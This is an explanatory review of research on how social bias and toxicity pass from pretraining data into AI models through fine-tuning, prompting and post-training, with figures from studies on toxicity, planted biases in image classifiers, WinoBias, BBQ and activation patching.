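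Differences between the models suggested that the data mattered. One model, CTRL, can write in different styles, and without a prompt its Wikipedia style produced less toxic text than its general web style. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers gave it the sentence openings. Further training gave more direct evidence. Training GPT-2 on about 150,000 additional non-toxic documents lowered the 48% figure for harmless openings to 23%, while training it on additional toxic documents raised the figure to 77%.

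The output of more recent models also depends strongly on the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to respond to offensive language with offensive language of their own. The instruction-tuned versions did so much less often but still produced some toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured the effect of toxic data by training a series of one-billion-parameter models from scratch. All the models learned from the same roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. The researchers added different amounts of text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, and trained two models at each level to reduce the influence of chance.

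When 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, the model's average toxicity score on a sample of Gehman and colleagues' prompts rose from 31 to 46 out of 100. On ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups, it rose from 41 to 50. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, the added forum posts must have caused the increase. But the model trained without 4chan text still scored 31 and 41, so filtered web data was far from enough to prevent toxic output. Li and colleagues also found that models trained with some 4chan data were easier to detoxify afterwards, which matters for the later question of whether developers should filter toxic text at all.

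Toxic text may also contribute to stereotypes. When Trhlik and colleagues removed every sentence their classifiers labelled toxic or hateful (3.39% of the dataset), the small model's stereotype scores dropped significantly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced the model's language ability equally but did not reduce bias as much. The dataset came from BabyLM, a research competition whose organisers have since released a detoxified version (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

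Trhlik and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely, to keep the information in them. This reduced bias surprisingly little, and the researchers suspected the rewriting had introduced Llama's own biases into the data.

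## Whether fine-tuning removes bias from pretraining

Web data shapes a base model's associations, but Steed and colleagues found that fine-tuning data explained more of the bias in their finished classifiers than those associations did. In other experiments, a bias from pretraining survived fine-tuning. These differed from their experiment with biographies in what the fine-tuning data contained, how many of the model's weights could change and how much freedom the task gave the model.

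### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple classifier to explain why a bias might survive. The classifier multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. During fine-tuning, each example changes a feature's weight in proportion to:

(predicted probability − correct label) × value of the feature

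If a feature never appears in the fine-tuning data, its value is always zero, so its weight never changes. The classifier keeps whatever it learned about that feature in pretraining, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

Real networks use the same weights for many features, so fine-tuning can disturb an old association by accident. To measure how much of a planted bias survives, the researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained ResNet-18 on the result, so that the network learned to link the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned it for other tasks, using pictures without yellow squares. They tested it by adding the square to test pictures and counting how often a correct answer became a wrong one.

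They fine-tuned the network in two ways. They either retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a label (frozen features), or let every weight change (full fine-tuning).

The planted bias survived both training on frozen features and full fine-tuning. With frozen features, the square caused more errors on every new task than it did in a network pretrained on clean pictures. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect, and other network designs were less affected than ResNet-18, so the evidence from the square is much stronger for frozen features.

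The researchers also tried to correct the bias by adding the square to randomly chosen fine-tuning pictures, regardless of what the pictures showed. Full fine-tuning on these pictures removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove all of it.

Biases from ordinary pretraining can also survive fine-tuning. A standard ImageNet model tends to label images containing a round yellow shape as tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, none of them tennis balls. A yellow circle still skewed the model's predictions, even after full fine-tuning, but it had no such effect on a model trained only on CIFAR-10. A large fine-tuning dataset evidently does little to remove a bias if it contains nothing related to that bias.

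The test closest to social bias used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The researchers trained a network to tell young faces from old ones, using 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women. It learned to classify men as old and women as young. They then fine-tuned it for the same task on 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of young and old people within each sex. One version of this dataset contained only women, another was 80% women and the last was half women and half men.

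With all three datasets and both methods of fine-tuning, the network remained more sensitive to sex than one pretrained on balanced faces. This is harder to explain than the result with the yellow square, because two of the datasets included young men and old women in the same numbers as old men and young women. One possible reason is that pretraining and fine-tuning used the same task, so the network could already classify most of the faces correctly and may have had few errors left to learn from.

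### Small changes to the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They let every weight change during fine-tuning and studied two kinds of bias separately. The first was spurious correlation, a misleading link such as one between a person's sex and bags under the eyes. The second was under-representation of some varieties of a thing, such as bar soap when most training pictures of soap showed pump bottles.

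To study spurious correlations, the researchers started with a deliberately biased network, trained to tell men from women. They fine-tuned it on 1,024 CelebA pictures to recognise one of 11 attributes, and compared it with networks pretrained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. For seven attributes, the biased network ended up no more biased than the most biased of the others. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), the choice of pretrained network affected how biased the fine-tuned network was.

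Bias from pretraining was more likely to remain if the attribute was strongly linked to one sex in the fine-tuning data or was harder to see than the person's sex. More fine-tuning data usually reduced this bias. The biased network caught up with the comparison network after fine-tuning on about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

More fine-tuning data did not always help. The researchers also built a set of everyday photographs in which the objects were strongly linked to the sex of the people shown. When they increased the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 10,000 of these photographs, the difference between the biased and comparison networks grew. They suspected that fine-tuning preserved the link because it was so useful for the task.

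They then used MoCo, a widely used pretrained model, to test whether a developer could offset the bias by choosing different fine-tuning pictures. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test data, and the researchers varied this share in the 1,024 fine-tuning pictures. In the table of results, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random picture with the attribute above one without it. A negative gap means that the model wrongly reported eye bags more often for men.

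| Women among people with eye bags | AUC | Gap in false positive rates, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

Shifting the data by ten percentage points cut the gap by about two fifths without reducing accuracy. Developers who can't collect more pictures can instead give more weight to those that contradict the stereotype. This was less effective and left a gap of 34 points at the 30% level.

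These results show that fine-tuning data can reduce a model's total bias, but not how much of that bias came from pretraining. At the 20% level, the fine-tuning pictures were themselves heavily skewed, so some of the improvement must come from avoiding bias that fine-tuning would otherwise have added.

The experiments on under-representation separate the two sources better. The researchers split an attribute into two varieties, such as light hair into blond and brown, and pretrained one network on each. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, half of each variety, the network that had not seen a variety in pretraining had a 0.124 lower AUC on it than the network that had. With 1,024 pictures, the difference was 0.036.

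In another set of tests, the neglected variety accounted for 10% of the positive fine-tuning examples. Raising its share to 30% made up for the gap in pretraining in six of 12 pairs with 128 pictures, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

The researchers found a similar effect with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from a wide range of countries. Models pretrained on ImageNet, which shows mostly richer regions, recognised these objects poorly. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, an ImageNet model had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on a more geographically diverse dataset. Doubling Dollar Street's share by adding about 13 pictures raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%. For this task, adding a few relevant pictures improved accuracy more than pretraining on the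 more diverse dataset, although both models were still wrong most of the time.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the network. That explanation fits the results for the yellow square, but not those for the faces, where the bias also remained after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures.

### CLIP models connected to a language model

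Planted biases and specially built networks make causes easier to identify but may exaggerate what happens with ordinary pretrained models. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared ten versions of CLIP that were about equally accurate but differed in bias. They connected each to the language model Phi-3 to make a system for describing pictures and answering questions about them. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, using the same data each time.

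If bias carries over, the most biased versions of CLIP should produce the most biased systems. The researchers checked this with 28 rank correlations, covering different measures of bias, tasks and groups. Most were weak and none was statistically significant, including the strongest, at 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). A version of CLIP that did better on lighter-skinned than darker-skinned people didn't reliably lead to a system with the same gap.

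The researchers attribute this to the models becoming more alike. For each model, they measured the similarity between every pair of pictures, then compared these scores across models. The average agreement between models' scores rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. Each connecting network had to translate CLIP's output into a form that the same language model could use, which may have erased many of the differences between the versions.

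The paper concludes from this that pretraining bias is largely irrelevant to bias in the finished systems, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A comparison between models also can't detect a bias that they all share. If all ten had learned from web pictures that nurses are women, the finished systems could all repeat the stereotype without producing any correlation.

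Measuring the bias of CLIP itself was also difficult. Among 29 versions, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures of guitars, so a ranking based on one set of pictures may not predict bias on another.

### Summaries that invent a nationality

Models that write text can express an association learned in pretraining in more ways than classifiers that choose a label. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied models that summarise articles. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality, and replaced the person's name with one from another country. In one example, they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara. The text still called him a French champion, but the summary said that he "was born in Tokyo,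 Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

The researchers counted how often a summary replaced the nationality in the text with the one suggested by the new name. They tested the pretrained models BART and PEGASUS after fine-tuning them on XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries. They also fine-tuned BART in two ways that change less of the model, by training either small added networks called adapters or only the last layer.

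| Model and weights trained | Names from the Americas | European names | Asian names | African names | Average length of copied passages (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% | 2.05 |
| BART, adapters | 2.06% | 8.14% | 12.76% | 1.37% | 1.72 |
| BART, last layer | 0.71% | 3.04% | 11.58% | 1.03% | 4.67 |
| PEGASUS, all | 0.62% | 1.37% | 4.57% | 1.60% | 8.53 |

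To trace the errors to pretraining, the researchers had the original models complete sentences such as "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___". BART named the expected country for 71% of Asian names and 14% of names from the Americas. Across countries, the strength of this association correlated with the error rate in summaries at about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on two cleaner news datasets, it made fewer errors, but the correlation rose to 0.91 and 0.94.

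A shared cause could explain this, as it did for the biographies, because news articles also pair Japanese names with Japan. Ladhak and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they did not alter BART's associations before fine-tuning. But the same pattern appeared with three fine-tuning datasets and two pretrained models, which makes pretraining the more likely source. The pattern may not reflect a stereotype about Asian people in particular. The researchers point out that Korean and Vietnamese names each suggest a single country, whereas people speak Swahili in several.

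Training fewer weights reduced the errors here, the reverse of what Salman and colleagues found with the yellow square. XSum itself may explain this, since earlier research had found the dataset noisy and the models trained on it prone to making up facts. Full fine-tuning may strengthen this tendency more than partial training does, while BART's pretraining determines which facts it makes up. Training only the last layer also made BART copy longer passages, which left less room for made-up facts, but its summaries were worse. Adapters roughly halved the overall error rate, from 12.87% to 6.71%, without more copying and with only a small loss of quality.

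### Politically skewed pretraining

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, after removing posts that a classifier had labeled hateful. They then fine-tuned each version on identical data to detect hate speech or misinformation, so any consistent difference between the fine-tuned models had to come from the added text.

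The models' politics were measured with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores social attitudes from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

After fine-tuning, the four versions differed only modestly in overall performance. On one hate speech dataset, with 76,736 training examples, their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each label) ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. On the misinformation dataset, with 20,690 training examples, they varied more, from 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit to 88.6% for the one trained on left-leaning news.

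Feng and colleagues put more emphasis on differences between groups. The left-leaning models scored about 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, and the right-leaning ones scored 88.8 and 88.0. The right-leaning models did slightly better on hate speech against white people. On misinformation from CNN, the left-leaning Reddit model scored 84.9 and the right-leaning one scored 90.8. Each model may be less likely to flag misinformation from sources that share its leaning.

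The pattern has exceptions. According to the paper, right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate speech against men, but the right-leaning Reddit model was the worst of the four. Both Reddit models scored 96.4 on the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet. The paper gives no margins of error for the group scores, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the effects of pretraining can persist through tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but those effects were mostly small.

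### Conditions for overwriting a bias

No experiment has varied all the relevant factors together, so the conditions below are inferences from comparing these studies, which used different models, tasks and measures of bias.

Whether the fine-tuning data contradicts the old bias seems to matter most. Full fine-tuning removed the planted association when yellow squares were placed at random in the data, but fine-tuning on 50,000 pictures without tennis balls left the tennis ball bias in place. Steed and colleagues' classifier likewise kept its association between "gay" and toxicity after they deleted every comment containing the word from the fine-tuning data. By the same reasoning, removing a bias before fine-tuning should have a lasting effect if the fine-tuning data contains nothing about that bias. This may be why *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*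 often found that it did.

A bias can also survive fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data agrees with it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a network component that focused on text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays instead of on the lungs. It did this in 123 of 200 images, and still did so in 121 of them after full fine-tuning. The researchers think this is because the text indicates where the X-ray was taken, which helps to predict disease. This is not a social bias, and switching the component off affected diagnoses no more for the images where it focused on the text than for the others.

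Including equal numbers of men and women in fine-tuning data does not guarantee that the data will contradict a bias from pretraining, as the failed rebalancing of the biographies showed. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) found that models still relied on misleading words after fine-tuning on data reweighted to weaken the links between those words and the answers. Models trained from scratch on the reweighted data had the same problem, so a bias that survives rebalancing does not necessarily come from pretraining.

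The amount of fine-tuning data matters mainly when the data counteracts the bias. Wang and Russakovsky found that a few hundred to a few thousand such images were enough to counter it. But image models fine-tuned on larger datasets were also more likely to acquire new biased associations, according to *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*.

Using a pretrained model can widen gaps between groups even when the model has no obvious bias to pass on. Salmani and Lewis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, compared two versions of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease, one pretrained on other images and one trained from scratch. The pretrained version had larger gaps in accuracy by sex and age, and was only slightly more accurate overall.

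The evidence on how many weights need to change is mixed. Changing all of them helps the new data correct a bias, as the yellow square example showed. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) similarly found that language models kept more of their original bias and toxicity when researchers trained only a small set of added weights. But *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared this method with full fine-tuning on models with up to seven billion parameters and found no consistent difference in fairness. Ladhak and colleagues got fewer biased errors by changing fewer weights. Full fine-tuning probably strengthens whatever the model learns from the new data, whether that reduces bias or adds to it.

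Finally, bias from pretraining has more influence when the task leaves room for guessing. Eye bags are harder to see than earrings, and the biased network needed about eight times as many pictures to stop relying on a person's sex when detecting them. A summariser can add information that nobody asked for, and BART added the wrong nationality even when the article stated the correct one. A classifier with clear evidence and only a few labels to choose from has less room to guess.

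The hiring tool vendor's 20,000 past applications may be enough to overwrite an association that they clearly contradict. They are less likely to help if the recruiters had the same biases as the model, or if very few applicants came from the affected group. If the tool also writes short candidate profiles, it could still invent a nationality from a name, even if its rankings were fair.

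## Whether bias carries over when a model is only prompted

Researchers often can't tell whether a bias survived fine-tuning or the model learned it again from the new data. Prompting avoids this problem because it leaves the weights, and the associations stored in them, unchanged. Any bias the prompted model shows must come from its weights, the wording of the prompt, or both.

It is still unclear how much a prompt changes the effect of the associations in a model's weights. A model might link mechanics with men when it continues a story but not when it answers a precise question. Many developers can only prompt, because fine-tuning costs too much or the model's owner keeps the weights private.

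### The same measure before and after a prompt

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. It covers 40 occupations, half of them held mostly by men in the United States and half mostly by women.

In half of the sentences, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person. An invented example is "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was late." The other half have only one possible reading, as in "The mechanic called the receptionist and gave her the invoice."

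The researchers first had each model continue a plain text, and recorded which occupation it matched with the pronoun. They then put the same sentences into multiple-choice questions, with the two occupations and "Unknown" as the options. Some prompts contained only the question (zero-shot prompting), while others began with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). For each occupation, they calculated:

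selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation with a male pronoun − rate with a female pronoun

A positive score means that the model favours men for the occupation, and a negative score means that it favours women. The model's average bias is the mean size of these scores, ignoring the signs. In this invented example, a prompt halves the bias for every occupation:

| Occupation | Chosen with "he" | Chosen with "she" | Bias before prompt | Bias after prompt |
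|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 70% | 30% | +40 | +20 |
| Writer | 45% | 55% | −10 | −5 |
| Nurse | 20% | 80% | −60 | −30 |

The average bias falls from 36.7 to 18.3 points, but the correlation between the last two columns is exactly 1, because the pattern across occupations stays the same.

### A similar pattern but often less bias

The correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for all four models. The table gives the average bias, in percentage points, before and after a zero-shot prompt. The paper prints the same zero-shot bias figures for Mistral 7B as for Llama 3 8B, probably by mistake, so the Mistral figures are unreliable.

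| Model | Ambiguous sentences | Unambiguous sentences | All sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.01 → 48.69 | 27.73 → 7.30 | 36.87 → 27.79 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.37 → 17.09 | 5.55 → 2.67 | 21.96 → 9.88 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 39.73 → 45.41 | 19.20 → 11.04 | 29.46 → 28.23 | 0.97 |

Prompting cut Llama 3 70B's average bias by more than half, although the correlation was still 0.94. Prompting reduced bias in all three models on sentences with only one correct reading, but on ambiguous sentences bias grew in two of the three. A direct question apparently helps a model use the grammar, but when the grammar doesn't determine the answer, the model may still rely on a stereotype.

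These models were instruction-tuned, so some of their associations could have come from post-training. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore also prompted the base versions of Mistral and Falcon, and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98.

To test for other kinds of bias, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B questions from BBQ-lite, which describes two people and asks, for example, which of them was rude. They counted the times the model chose each group and scored the group by the share of those answers that were to questions about bad behaviour. A score of 0.5 is neutral. If the model chose "the poor person" 60 times and 45 of those answers were to questions about bad behaviour, the score would be 0.75.

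| Category | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The zero-shot correlations for nationality and sexual orientation are much weaker than the one for gender. A correlation of 0.42 means that bias before prompting accounts for only about 18% of the variation in bias after prompting. The paper presents only categories with statistically significant baseline results, so it may leave out weaker correlations.

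The correlation for age is less impressive than it looks because it covers only two groups, old and not old, over five runs with different random settings. A straight line can always pass through two points, so the correlation will be close to 1 if the same group scores higher each time and the runs differ little.

### Prompts meant to reduce bias

*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, tested whether instructions could stop bias from carrying over. The team told the same four models either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. For Llama 3 8B, the best zero-shot instruction to be fair lowered the average bias from 27.79 to 25.83 points, and the worst instruction to be biased raised it to 32.79. For Llama 3 70B, even the best fairness instruction raised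 the bias, from 9.88 to 11.81. The correlation between bias before and after prompting never fell below 0.92.

Solved examples had a larger effect on the size of the bias. In the later study, Sivakumar and colleagues gave 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes to Llama 3 8B, with the most biased occupations appearing most often. This lowered the average bias to 15.13 points. On unambiguous sentences, the bias for many occupations switched from favouring one sex to favouring the other. Overall, the correlation was still about 0.9.

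Asking the model to explain or reconsider its answers slightly increased Llama 3 8B's bias. Two other approaches had stronger effects. One replaced terms in the sentence with neutral placeholders before asking about the original version. The other began the prompt with a reversed stereotype, such as a claim that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table gives the average bias, with the correlation in brackets.

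| Model | No remedy | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79 (0.98) | 5.67 (0.69) | 18.05 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88 (0.94) | 5.98 (0.88) | 28.96 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23 (0.97) | 17.98 (0.93) | 15.48 (0.87) |

No remedy worked consistently. The reversed stereotype nearly tripled Llama 3 70B's bias, apparently because the model followed the false claim too closely. Placeholders reduced bias in all three models, but Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences fell from 92.8% to 77.1%. On BBQ-lite, placeholders lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about physical appearance from 76.5% to 59.4%.

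The paper's main test of these remedies is whether they bring the correlation below 0.7. Placeholders failed that test in Llama 3 70B and Falcon, even though they cut the average bias by more than a third in both. Users would probably care more about the size of the bias than about whether the remaining bias follows the old pattern.

Sivakumar and colleagues state that their results show correlation, not cause. Testing cause would require changing a model's associations and checking whether its prompted answers also changed. They did part of this with Mistral by neutralising the ten attention components that contributed most to the bias. This lowered the average from 34.06 to 26.95 points, but they measured the effect only on plain text continuation, not on prompted answers.

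### Why other studies found weak links

These high correlations contrast with several earlier studies, which compared different measures of bias before and after adaptation. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made English and Spanish word embeddings more or less biased, either by altering their training text or by moving words closer together or further apart in the embeddings. They then used the embeddings in programs that matched pronouns to people or detected hate speech.

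Hundreds of trained models showed no reliable link between bias in the embeddings and bias in the programs that used them. The measure of bias in the embeddings was the effect size developed by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task, where both measures relied on words about careers, but it appeared with only one of the two types of embedding. For hate speech in English, bias in the embeddings correlated positively with the gap in detection rates when the embeddings were altered one way, and negatively when they were altered the other way.

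The choice of words explains some of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis, this time measuring embedding bias with words from the tests of the finished programs. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even for pronouns, an embedding with a measured bias of zero led to a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. A measure can therefore predict which program will be more biased, but a score of zero does not show that a program is free of bias.

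Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, also found that matching the measures could strengthen the correlation between them. They tested 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They first measured how closely each model's embeddings linked groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, and compared this with the toxicity of the text the model generated. For gender, the correlation was 0.21, but it rose to 0.91 when they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones. The same change made no difference for race.

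The sentence around a word also affects the measured bias. Researchers often place the word in a short template, such as "This is the ___", and assume that the rest of the sentence carries no meaning. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* by scoring 20 random sets of occupations with several templates. Templates that measured the same bias should have ranked the sets in a similar order, but many of the correlations between templates were weak, and the one between "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" was slightly negative.

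Delobelle and colleagues also fine-tuned five models to predict occupations from biographies. Some measures of bias in the pretrained models correlated strongly with bias on this task, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, correlated only weakly. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link.

The choice of dataset can determine whether a classifier's internal representations appear linked to its bias. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) measured how easily a program could extract gender from these representations. When they used the biographies the classifier had to label, this measurement accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of the classifier's bias, compared with 2.5% when they used WinoBias sentences.

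Differences in how bias is scored can also hide a link. StereoSet counts how often a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so a pair with probabilities of 51% and 49% counts as much as one with 99% and 1%. Two models can both score 60 even if one of them would produce stereotypes far more often when it writes. Cao and colleagues scored each model by how much its results varied between groups, so a model biased against one religion can get the same score as a model biased against another.

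Random error in either measure also weakens the correlation. A standard formula in statistics gives the expected effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each measure's variation that isn't random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected observed correlation is only 0.4.

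Fine-tuning does not explain all the weak correlations, because Cao and colleagues tested generated text using pretrained models without changing their weights. The correlation between StereoSet scores and stereotypes in the text was −0.32 for gender and −0.18 for race, and neither was statistically significant. Matching the racial groups in the two measures raised the correlation for race only to 0.08. Either the measures were still too different or too noisy, or a model's preference for stereotyped sentences has little to do with what it writes.

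### When a shared measure makes a link nearly certain

Sivakumar and colleagues avoided these mismatches by using one measure throughout, but the two conditions they compared were too similar. They used the same model weights, sentences and occupations each time. Even the test "before" prompting gave the model a text to continue, so the conditions differed mainly in the format of the question. Such similar conditions should produce a strong correlation unless the format drastically changed the model's behaviour.

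The choice of occupations also pushes the correlation up. Suppose a model's bias, both before and after prompting, averages +40 points for the 20 male-dominated occupations and −40 for the 20 female-dominated ones, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Even if the scores within each group before prompting had no relation to those afterwards, the correlation across all 40 occupations would be 40² / (40² + 10²), or 0.94. The correlation can therefore be this high when the model does little more than keep linking mechanics with men and nurses with women.

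A high correlation across occupations does not prove that a bias came from pretraining. Steed and colleagues' classifiers had very similar biases with and without pretraining, which shows that two sets of scores can easily agree when both reflect familiar stereotypes about jobs.

A more informative test is whether models with more bias before prompting also have more afterwards, though the four models compared here are too few to settle this. Llama 3 70B had the least bias both before prompting and with few-shot prompts. The other three changed order, with Llama 3 8B going from the most biased of the four to the second least.

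*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. It measured the models' associations with the surnames separately from their decisions. For associations, each model divided 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. For decisions, the models scored invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname.

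Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its scores for candidates hardly differed. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was small enough to pass a practical equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. The correlation between association and decision was 0.20 across models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

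These prompts left the models little to guess, because each candidate's profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and the main version of the task specified how much weight to give each. They resemble the unambiguous WinoBias sentences, on which prompted models also showed much less bias. Nearly all the effects on decisions were close to zero, so there was little variation for the associations to predict. The small effects are therefore stronger evidence than the low correlations are that a model can contain a stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions.

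## Whether instruction tuning and preference training remove bias

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which tends to make them less toxic. But in the open models that researchers have followed through training, it left most stereotyped associations between groups and traits in place. It also changed how some of these associations appear in the models' writing, and added biases that most base models barely had.

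### When stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one, they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair from CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet.

In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, bias scores rose most sharply during the first 6.82% of pretraining, which was still about 270 billion tokens. In a separate run covering the earliest steps, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% to 58% within 20,000 steps. After this early rise, overall scores stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining, midtraining and post-training, though some categories shifted slightly.

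The model's general language ability improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that it learns both stereotypes and ordinary language from which words appear together. The models generally preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training data, even after the researchers adjusted for how common each word was. This relationship was absent at the start of training, had emerged by step 2,000 and persisted through post-training. The correlation across individual test items is better evidence than the timing, which proves little alone because many things improve early in training.

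### Data recipes and chance

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data, and found no simple rule for choosing data that reduces this early bias. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the pages that a quality classifier ranked in the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points for one web dataset and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

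Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also compared ten copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores for physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44 points, or 14 of the category's 72 sentence pairs. Yahia and colleagues used one training run per data recipe, so a difference of a point or two could disappear with another seed.

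### Tracing a stereotype inside a model

A model's score might stay the same even if post-training changed how the model arrives at it. Yahia and colleagues looked for such changes with activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The method replaces activations one at a time to find out which of them affect the output:

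1. **Clean run.** The model processes "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The researchers save the activations and record how much more probable the model finds the stereotyped version.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", which hides much of the information about the group. The preference for the stereotype usually shrinks.
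3. **Patched run.** They keep the noise but replace one activation with the saved copy from the clean run. If the preference returns, that activation carries information that helps to produce it.

They repeat the third step for each token and layer, and calculate:

share recovered = (patched preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference)

For gender stereotypes, OLMo 2's preference before post-training was 0.241 in the clean run and about 0.145 in the corrupted run, measured as a difference in average log probability per token. Restoring the first layer's activation for the word that names the group recovered 70% of the gap between the runs, raising the preference to about 0.212. After post-training, the same restoration recovered 69% of the gap.

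The pattern across layers was also similar before and after post-training in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Yahia and colleagues then patched activations from each base model into its post-trained version, and the reverse. At the first layer, activations from the other version worked about as well as the model's own, with the share recovered differing by at most 0.024. The researchers conclude that post-training preserves the internal representation of the bias.

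The strength of the stereotyped preferences changed modestly across nine comparisons, with results ranging from an 8.9% decrease to a 14.1% increase. Only three changes were statistically significant, and all three were increases.

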